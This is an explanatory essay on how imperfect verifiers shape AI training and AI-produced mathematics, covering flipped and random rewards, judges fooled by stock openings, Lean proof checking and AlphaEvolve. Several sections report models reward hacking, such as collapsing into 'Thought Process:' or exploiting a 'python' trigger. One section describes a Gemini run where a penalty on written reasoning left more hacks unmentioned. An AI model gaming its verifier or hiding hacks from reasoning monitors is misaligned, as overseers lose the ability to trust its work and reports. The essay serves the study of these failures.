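
In other experiments, models learned even when many of the rewards were wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a gap of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. When the rewards on half the questions were flipped, the model learned nothing. Lv and colleagues conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training, and so do Plesner and colleagues, who flipped rewards on programming problems.

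Tolerance for wrong rewards varies, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, even though the gap was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. If training includes the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, then in Rad and colleagues' equation the model settles at a compromise between the rewards and the reference copy. A smaller gap makes that compromise less accurate, and longer training does not recover the lost accuracy.

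### Errors the model can exploit

Suppose instead that the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects all ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts one particular kind of flawed answer, the exploit. At the start 20% of attempts are correct, almost all the rest are ordinary wrong answers, and one attempt in a million is the exploit. Each type grows in proportion to its reward advantage:

$$\frac{dx_i}{d\tau} = x_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

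Here $x_i$ is the type's share of attempts, $r_i$ is its average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. In the ratio of exploits to correct answers, $\bar r$ cancels:

$$\frac{x_{\text{exploit}}}{x_{\text{correct}}} = \frac{0.000001}{0.2}\,e^{(1-0.9)\tau}$$

The ratio passes 1 when $\tau = \ln(200{,}000)/0.1$, or about 122. If the exploit had started a thousand times rarer, it would have overtaken the correct answers only 69 units later.

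| Training time $\tau$ | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 0.0001% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.001% | 90% |
| 50 | 99.9% | about 0 | 0.07% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | about 0 | 10% | 91% |
| 122 | 50% | about 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 150 | 6% | about 0 | 94% | 99% |

From $\tau=50$ on, someone watching only the acceptance rate would see it improve from 90% to 99% while accuracy fell from 99.9% to 6%.

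The gap $t-f$ starts at 0.9, which does not show that it will later turn negative. $f$ is an average over all wrong answers, and training changes which wrong answers the model gives. As the ordinary ones disappear, the exploit makes up a growing share of the rest, so $f$ climbs towards 1. The gap turns negative at about $\tau=16$, when 99.997% of answers are still correct.

The exploit wins no matter how rare it is at first, but only if training goes on long enough. A real run samples a limited number of attempts and cannot reward an exploit that never appears among them. In Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO without a drift penalty, a type's growth also depends on how common it already is, so a rare exploit spreads far more slowly than under the simple rule.

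*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted exploits of this kind in controlled arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6% of tasks, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. This fits the calculation, since an exploit must earn more reward than a correct answer for the model to learn it. The damage tracked the trigger's reward advantage multiplied by how often the model produced the trigger at the start, so a trigger's rarity does offer some protection in runs of ordinary length. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that a model exploited a deliberately weakened judge after roughly 300 rewarded examples.

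Training on faulty rewards does not always make false acceptances more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming problems whose tests had accidental gaps. Close to half of the reward wrongly given because of those gaps went to programs with real bugs, but the share of false acceptances did not grow in any family. One likely reason is that a gap in one problem's tests helps only with that problem, while a word like "python" worked on all of them.

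### Graders that accept empty answers

Some responses can fool language models used as graders on almost every question. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave graders responses that contained no answer, such as a single colon or a stock opening like "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These graders are several generations old. Larger graders were not reliably harder to fool.

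Models find these weaknesses on their own during training. In one run with a grader that accepted stock openings, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues trained a model on maths problems against a judge that answered yes or no, and five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers and within about 170 steps. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also tests strings of bare punctuation and short repeated phrases, such as "Final Decision: Yes" five times in a row.

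Li and colleagues then retrained the judge to reject the strings they had found. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets and cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

### Models that improve on random rewards

A reward that depends on a coin toss has a gap of zero, so it should teach a model nothing about correctness. In the Python experiment above, the coin-toss setting gained only 0.6 points. But in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts that Qwen models also improved when the reward depended only on the answer's format, and even when it went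 to incorrect answers.

Gupta and Joshi report that two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a competition held after the model's release.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues pointed to the cap on how far a single update can shift probabilities. They argued that with random rewards the cap favours what the model already tends to do, and that Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which works well on these problems.

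*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to contamination, where the model has already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* likewise argues that training on spurious rewards shifts the model towards retrieving memorised answers.

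*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers have found contamination only in the test problems, and it argues that random-reward training mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi also describe two objections to the original explanation, that the cap's effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. They consider the question open.

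All these accounts start from abilities or answers the model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts these at the centre of its explanation. It trained versions of OLMo-2 on prompts made of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a maths problem. If a model can already respond to a prompt with useful behaviour, some random updates will reinforce that behaviour.

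A rise in a benchmark score after RLVR does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the verifier. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. A convincing study needs a random-reward run for comparison, test problems newer than the model, and more than one model family. Using several families matters because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, some alongside other families.

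This also complicates the evidence that noise is harmless. Lv and colleagues' most striking result came from a Qwen model on MATH-500, so part of the rise may have had little to do with the verdicts. But the same model learned nothing when they flipped the verdicts on half of the questions, so the verdicts must have contributed something.

### Optimising an imperfect score too far

Researchers had studied the same problem in reward models before verifiable rewards became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people's true preferences. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's outputs.

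They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They tried two ways of optimising. One, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

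with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. In the first formula, $\alpha$ is how quickly the true score improves at the start. In both, $\beta$ is how strongly the imitation's errors pull it back down. The gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps going up. The peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true score fell.

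In *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined repeated sampling, where a model keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. By the earlier precision argument, an imperfect test suite limits accuracy however many attempts the model makes. They found that programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, so even with unlimited attempts, a weak model could not match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model on a single attempt. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the best number of attempts can be below ten.

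A small example shows why more attempts can hurt. Suppose a model solves half of its problems with a 50% chance on each attempt and never solves the other half, and the verifier again has $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%. After ten attempts, the verifier has accepted an answer for 99.8% of the solvable problems and 40% of the unsolvable ones. After a hundred attempts, the share for solvable problems has hardly changed, but the share for unsolvable problems has risen to 99%, so almost all the problems that get their first accepted answer after the tenth attempt get a wrong one.

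Later work complicated both accounts. Rule-based rewards replaced reward models for mathematics and code partly because researchers thought models could not game them, but the errors described above were then discovered. Exploits can also cause a sudden collapse that a smooth curve fitted to earlier training would not predict. A stronger generator is not always safer, because although it makes fewer mistakes, they can be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, working without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker generator but only 17% from a stronger one.

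A verifier's accuracy before training is also a poor predictor of how well it will work as a reward. In the survey, a checker far more accurate than a standard rule-based one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another reward model withstood attacks but failed when a model trained against it.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

A score can also improve because the model stops showing the behavior that the score measures. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning.

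Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of its hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

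The solutions suggest that hacking had increased, but a count of its mentions in the reasoning would have shown a drop of more than half. The reasoning was still of some use, because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But this is one small run and one comparison, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

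### When a system trains on its own discoveries

The cases discussed so far involve false acceptances when a model trains on a fixed set of questions. A research system could also keep the results it accepts, train on them and use the new model to look for more results. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses this loop mathematically.

In each round the model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, the system adds these to its stock of knowledge, and then it retrains. Let $M$ be the share of candidates that are true and new, and $U$ the share that are false. The remaining candidates are true but already known. If each new truth is rare enough that it seldom appears twice in a round, the false share of the new acceptances is about

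$$\frac{fU}{tM + fU}$$

This is the precision formula with one change, which is that rediscovering a known truth no longer counts as a success. As the system uses up the easy discoveries, $M$ shrinks, and a false positive rate that used to be harmless begins to dominate. To keep the false share below some limit $c$, the system needs

$$f \le \frac{tM}{U}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of true candidates and only 0.1% of false ones, and half of all candidates are false.

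| New true candidates ($M$) | False share of new acceptances | Highest $f$ that keeps it at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 36% | 0.02% |
| 0.01% | 85% | 0.002% |

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. The verifier in the table never gets worse, but it has to become a thousand times stricter as new truths become rarer.

Retraining can reinforce false results. In their model, each round multiplies the probability of a result by a factor that depends on the score it gets for being in the stock or resembling results already there. If a false result gets in and keeps scoring higher than a true one that nobody has found yet, its advantage compounds with each round. The system keeps regenerating the false result and may never generate the true one. Pulling every new model back towards a fixed starting distribution limits this drift, but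 it doesn't remove the false results already in the stock and can't produce ideas that the starting distribution would never generate.

The analysis counts a false result each time the verifier accepts it but a true result only the first time. A system that discarded duplicates would do better than the table suggests if it kept making the same few mistakes. The problem would remain if there were many more new false results to find than new true ones, which seems likely in most fields.

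*NOVA* is theoretical, and the closest experiments train models on their own majority answers to maths problems instead of an answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. A little outside checking made a large difference. When one study rewarded the majority answer only if it also passed a check in the proof language Lean, a model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. Another study used correct answers for a fifth of the problems, which prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems but not when they chose them at random.

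## Mathematical proofs, checked by computer or by a trained model

The Lean check in that study worked almost as well as an answer key because Lean hardly ever accepts a wrong proof. A model can therefore fail a thousand times on a problem and still produce a proof that people can trust. Mathematics is the best place to see what AI can do when checking is nearly perfect, and what people still have to check themselves.

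### How Lean checks a proof

Lean checks a proof by comparing types. Every object in Lean has a type; the type of 3, for example, is "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", one writes a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. Lean works out the type of the function's output and compares it with "B and A". If the function returned the pair in its original order, the types would differ and Lean would reject the proof. The proof of a research theorem is the same kind of object, with far more parts.

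People and AI models rarely write these objects out in full. They write short Lean commands, called tactics, to simplify an expression or argue by induction, and other software expands the commands into the complete object. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that object from the beginning. A faulty tactic or a model's mistake can waste time, but it can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

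The kernel does have to be sound. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug and could well have more. Such a bug could let through a proof of a false statement. In training, it would be the worst kind of exploit, because it might work on every problem. Checking a proof with a second, independently written kernel reduces the risk.

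An author can also make an unproved theorem compile in Lean by adding an axiom that assumes the result or by marking a gap with the keyword "sorry". Both are easy to catch because Lean can list what a theorem assumes. Lean's standard rules are about as safe from contradiction as those of ordinary mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate the usual axioms of set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some stronger axioms added.

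### A correct proof of the wrong statement

That leaves the statement and the definitions it uses, and here Lean is no help. Xena illustrates the problem with two lines of code which say that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

This statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. It still compiles because Lean only requires a statement to be well-formed.

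People would soon discover this mistake, because every attempt at a proof would fail. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is harder to notice. If someone accidentally added a condition that no number satisfies, the theorem would be true only because it applied to no numbers. A model would prove it in seconds, and Lean would accept the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. One of them announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is not the conjecture but Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in itself. For about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code (13%), the code similarly doesn't cover the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who sees a paper next to a Lean file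 that compiles can easily conclude that a computer has confirmed the headline result.

An expert can usually check quickly whether a formal statement matches the intended one, unless it rests on layers of new definitions. Human experts have checked the nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Lean's main library, mathlib, but the library lacks many of the concepts that research problems need. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib.

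An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. According to Xena's post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition on the list were garbled, the real group would be missing, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a proof would not rule out an error that makes the theorem easier, such as a definition of "simple" that excludes too many groups.

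Even when the formal statement is faithful, a Lean proof of it doesn't show that the accompanying written argument is correct. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two versions and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still stands if the formal statement is the right one, since Lean needs only some valid proof, but the Lean file can't be treated as a check on the paper. Mathematicians learn from the written argument, and an AI translator that only has to produce code that compiles can repair or replace a faulty step without reporting the change.

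Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem. As with the halting problem, this result concerns a method that must work for every input. An expert may still be able to check a particular statement, or ask the author to rewrite an ambiguous sentence.

### The results of 2026

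Until recently, formal proof was too laborious for most research. Formalising Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The result was 13 million lines, five times the size of mathlib. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at it, but his computer ran out of memory compiling it, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

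Fermat's theorem already had a human proof, but over the summer and autumn OpenAI released results on open problems. On 1 August it released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean certificates (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). A far larger release followed in October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed to its model, and 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. By November, Xena put the collection at 722 papers, about 45% of which had at least some Lean code.

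*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one of the October results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that also has a Lean version. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving any problem in NP. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

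*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

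### What the Yang–Mills committee had to check

The best record of what people still have to do after a computer checks a proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October, OpenAI announced a Lean proof that the pure quantum version of the theory exists in four dimensions, meaning that it is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

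In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI's model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Mathematicians have long known how to construct simpler quantum theories that satisfy the usual general axioms, such as ones whose particles never interact, so a theorem showing only that some theory satisfies those axioms would be correct but uninteresting. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

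This is a real case in which a correct proof established less than was announced. The construction turned out to be good enough, but Lean could not have shown this, because it had no record of what was announced. People who knew the physics had to identify which further properties would rule out a construction that satisfied the formal statement but not the announced claim. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which a proof checker does not check.

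Checking one theorem took weeks. The committee then released the rest of the material OpenAI had sent, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems it already knew about.

### Training a model to grade written proofs

Most mathematics is written only in ordinary language, and a model that grades written proofs could use all of it. Training on numerical answers doesn't teach a model to grade proofs, and many proofs don't end in a number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. Zhihong Shao's team at DeepSeek, which is not the group behind the random-reward experiments, set out to train a verifier that needs no reference solution.

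They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had a model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the errors it finds, and predicts the grade. If the experts gave $s$ and the verifier predicts $s'$, it earns

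$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

The verifier can exploit this reward by predicting the correct low grade for a bad proof and inventing the errors. To prevent this, the experts also graded a set of the verifier's reports, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score reduces the reward for invented errors. The average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier also produced those scores, so they may overstate the improvement in a verifier trained to raise them. The accuracy of the predicted grades stayed the same, but better reports are still useful because a generator can only repair errors that exist.

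The generator writes a proof $Y$ and then an assessment $Z$ of its own proof, with a grade. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

Here $R_Y = s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ is the grade the generator gave its own proof, $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the self-assessment, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 0 if the answer does not follow the required layout. The maximum reward for a proof with a flawless written assessment is as follows.

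| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting failure earns a small reward and falsely claiming success earns none, but a correct proof earns much more than either, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its own errors before it answers. The verifier judges correctness, so a wrong proof that it accepts can also earn the full 1.00.

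As the generator improves, its errors get subtler, so the verifier has to improve too, and having experts grade ever harder proofs is slow. DeepSeek automated the grading. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports an error, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and the majority decides whether it is upheld. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade are upheld, the proof gets that grade. If no reported error is upheld, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to a human expert or is discarded. The results become training data for the next verifier. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely, and in spot checks its grades agreed well with the experts' grades.

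Both models are necessary because repeating the analysis makes false alarms more likely as well as detections. If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of catching it. But if one analysis has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a correct proof, 64 of them have a 96% chance of raising at least one, so without the meta-verifier almost every correct proof would fail. The analyses all come from a single model, though, so repeating them doesn't help with a flaw that the model cannot detect at all.

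For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts then graded the top proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from China's 2024 olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. The proofs that experts judged complete had passed all 64 checks, and on the problems it failed, the model usually could identify the real gaps in its proofs. These 24 problems are better evidence than DeepSeek's comparison with rival models on 91 easier problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

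A year later, competition results like these are unremarkable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini Deep Think that also generates, verifies and revises proofs in ordinary language. It wrote a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. More than half of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release also lacked a complete Lean certificate. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within four days, which they consider normal for research at this level. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code, and all of them failed because of a sign error. These are few known errors for so many papers, but hardly anyone can have read them closely in four days.

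### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Passing an AI verifier meant much less when Google tried Aletheia on open problems in bulk. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps in an online database. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran the agent on 700 that the database listed as open. Its verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 candidate solutions to human experts. Twelve were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 turned out like this:

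| Experts' finding | Candidates | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but beside the point | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 | 4% |
| Correct and apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |

The verifier's precision depends on what counts as a success. It is 31.5% (63 of 200 candidates) if any valid proof counts, 6.5% if the proof must answer the question Erdős was asking, and 2.5% if the answer must also be new. The experts read 40 candidates for every new result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits the agent with only four solved problems, which would raise that number to 50.

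Nobody graded the rejected candidates, so the verifier's error rates can only be estimated roughly. If the other 488 problems each ended in one wrong answer, about 9% of all the final answers were correct, and the verifier accepted 22% of the wrong ones. That rate would be tolerable in a competition, where a strong model solves most problems, but not on open problems, where correct answers are rare. Because the agent revises its drafts after each check, the 22% describes the whole procedure better than it describes any single verdict.

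The 50 proofs that were beside the point failed differently. Their mathematics is valid, but the agent had read the question in a way that made it easy or empty. A perfect proof checker would not have caught this. If Lean had accepted exactly the 63 correct proofs, each formalised under the agent's own reading, only 13 of them (21%) would have answered the intended question. Sometimes the error is in the database. Problem 75, which Feng and colleagues discuss separately, was misstated there, and a faithful translation into Lean would have reproduced the mistake.

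Checking whether a result was new required a difficult literature search. Problem 397, which the agent solved, had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, and warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training text without identifying its source.

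The study dates from January, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger, so its precision figures are surely out of date. Its categories still apply. The Yang–Mills committee encountered both of the non-mathematical categories, a statement that missed the point and reliance on earlier work, in one of the most closely examined results of the year.

### Is it the checking, or is it mathematics?

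Results in 2026 appeared to strongly support the verifier's law. Lean meets four of Wei's five conditions and lacks only partial credit. Ding and colleagues call formal theorem proving the purest case of a built-in verifier. They describe systems that train with a proof assistant in the loop, including some that never run out of practice problems because they generate their own conjectures and try to prove them. They take these successes to show that a discovery is trustworthy when a verifier determines what counts, which is a different claim from the one that verification limits how far AI can advance.

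The evidence doesn't support the strictest version of that claim, that progress needs an exact automatic check. DeepSeek trained its generator without Lean, using a verifier that began as an imitation of human graders. The Google system that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad also worked in ordinary language, while an earlier Google system that used formal proofs had reached silver in 2024 with a great deal of computation. A looser version, that progress needs some form of grading, is still consistent with the evidence, because something still graded these systems. Written proofs are also unusually easy to grade, because everything needed to judge a proof is on the page or in cited work, whereas a paper in biology depends on what happened in a laboratory the reader never saw.

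Mathematics has other advantages that have little to do with checking. Centuries of it are available as text, and some of the success must come from the model having read more than any mathematician could, since eight of 13 useful answers to "open" problems were already in the literature. Attempts are also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each October result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. The model solved about one problem in eleven, so if its failures cost as much as its successes, each solution cost between $1,100 and $11,000, which is too little to pay for eleven drug trials.

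Easy attempts and good checking are each of little use without the other, so they shouldn't be treated as rival explanations. A thousand attempts with a poor verifier produce a pile of candidates like the Erdős ones, and even a perfect verifier achieves very little if it has only one attempt a year to check. The effect of abundant text is easier to isolate. A fair test would be to train a model in a newly invented formal system that has a perfect checker but almost no literature, and see whether it makes comparable progress.

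The share of counterexamples among AI results is evidence against the idea that AI is good only at what is easiest to check. Counterexamples are often simpler to verify than general proofs, so they would dominate if that idea were right, but they made up 21% of the October results. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples accounted for a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. Lean may also explain this, because a long formal proof is nearly as easy to check as a short one.

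All of these counts cover problems that somebody had already posed. They leave out the parts of mathematics that have no checker, such as choosing a fruitful definition, noticing which conjectures matter, or explaining why a theorem is true. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. Understanding the new ideas in all 372 papers would take people a long time, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who did could do all sorts of things with them.

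They have not yet caught up with even the first step. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Xena reported that many of the papers had still not undergone the necessary tests, though there was no reason to expect them to fail. The Yang–Mills committee is now receiving submissions from other researchers too, and says it cannot promise to review each one.

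## AI research scored by a fixed measure

Lean can check proofs, but most research on AI systems doesn't produce them. A researcher changes a training method or some code and sees whether a number, such as a running time or a test score, improves. If a program can compute that number, an AI agent (a model that runs code and acts on the results over many steps) can test its own ideas for days without a person to judge them.

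### AlphaEvolve and a 56-year-old record

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error. A person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluation function that runs any program and returns a score. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks a program from its database, plus a few other past programs as inspiration.
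2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model replies with edits to particular lines, and the system applies them.
4. The evaluation function runs the new program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

The loop is more likely to reuse high-scoring entries, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't refine only one idea. Unlike reinforcement learning, the loop never changes the language model, so any progress it makes is stored in the database.

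Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices the textbook way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that needs seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it to blocks, then again inside each block, brings the 4×4 case down to 49. A method of this kind with $R$ multiplications has the form

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_i u_{ri}\,a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{rj}\,b_j\Big), \qquad c_k = \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_{rk}\,m_r$$

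where $a_i$, $b_j$ and $c_k$ are the 16 entries of the two matrices and of their product. The fixed numbers $u$, $v$ and $w$ define the method, and it works for every pair of matrices if

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk} = T_{ijk} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k$$

where $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if the product $a_i b_j$ belongs in $c_k$ and 0 otherwise. That makes 4,096 equations. A computer can check them in an instant, but nobody knows a quick way to find numbers that satisfy them with a small $R$.

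AlphaEvolve started with a standard program that searches for such numbers by gradually adjusting them to reduce the error, and it evolved that program. The evaluation function ran each version from several random starting points and rounded the numbers to the nearest whole or half number to make any solution exact. The score was the smallest $R$ that worked, along with the share of starting points that reached it, so a more reliable version scored better even if it didn't lower $R$. After 15 rounds of edits, which among other things added random noise and a penalty for numbers far from whole or half values, the program found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. Nobody had beaten 49 in this setting for 56 years. Saving one multiplication in 49 is a 2% reduction, but the method also applies to blocks within blocks, so the savings compound to about 12% for two 4,096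 × 4,096 matrices.

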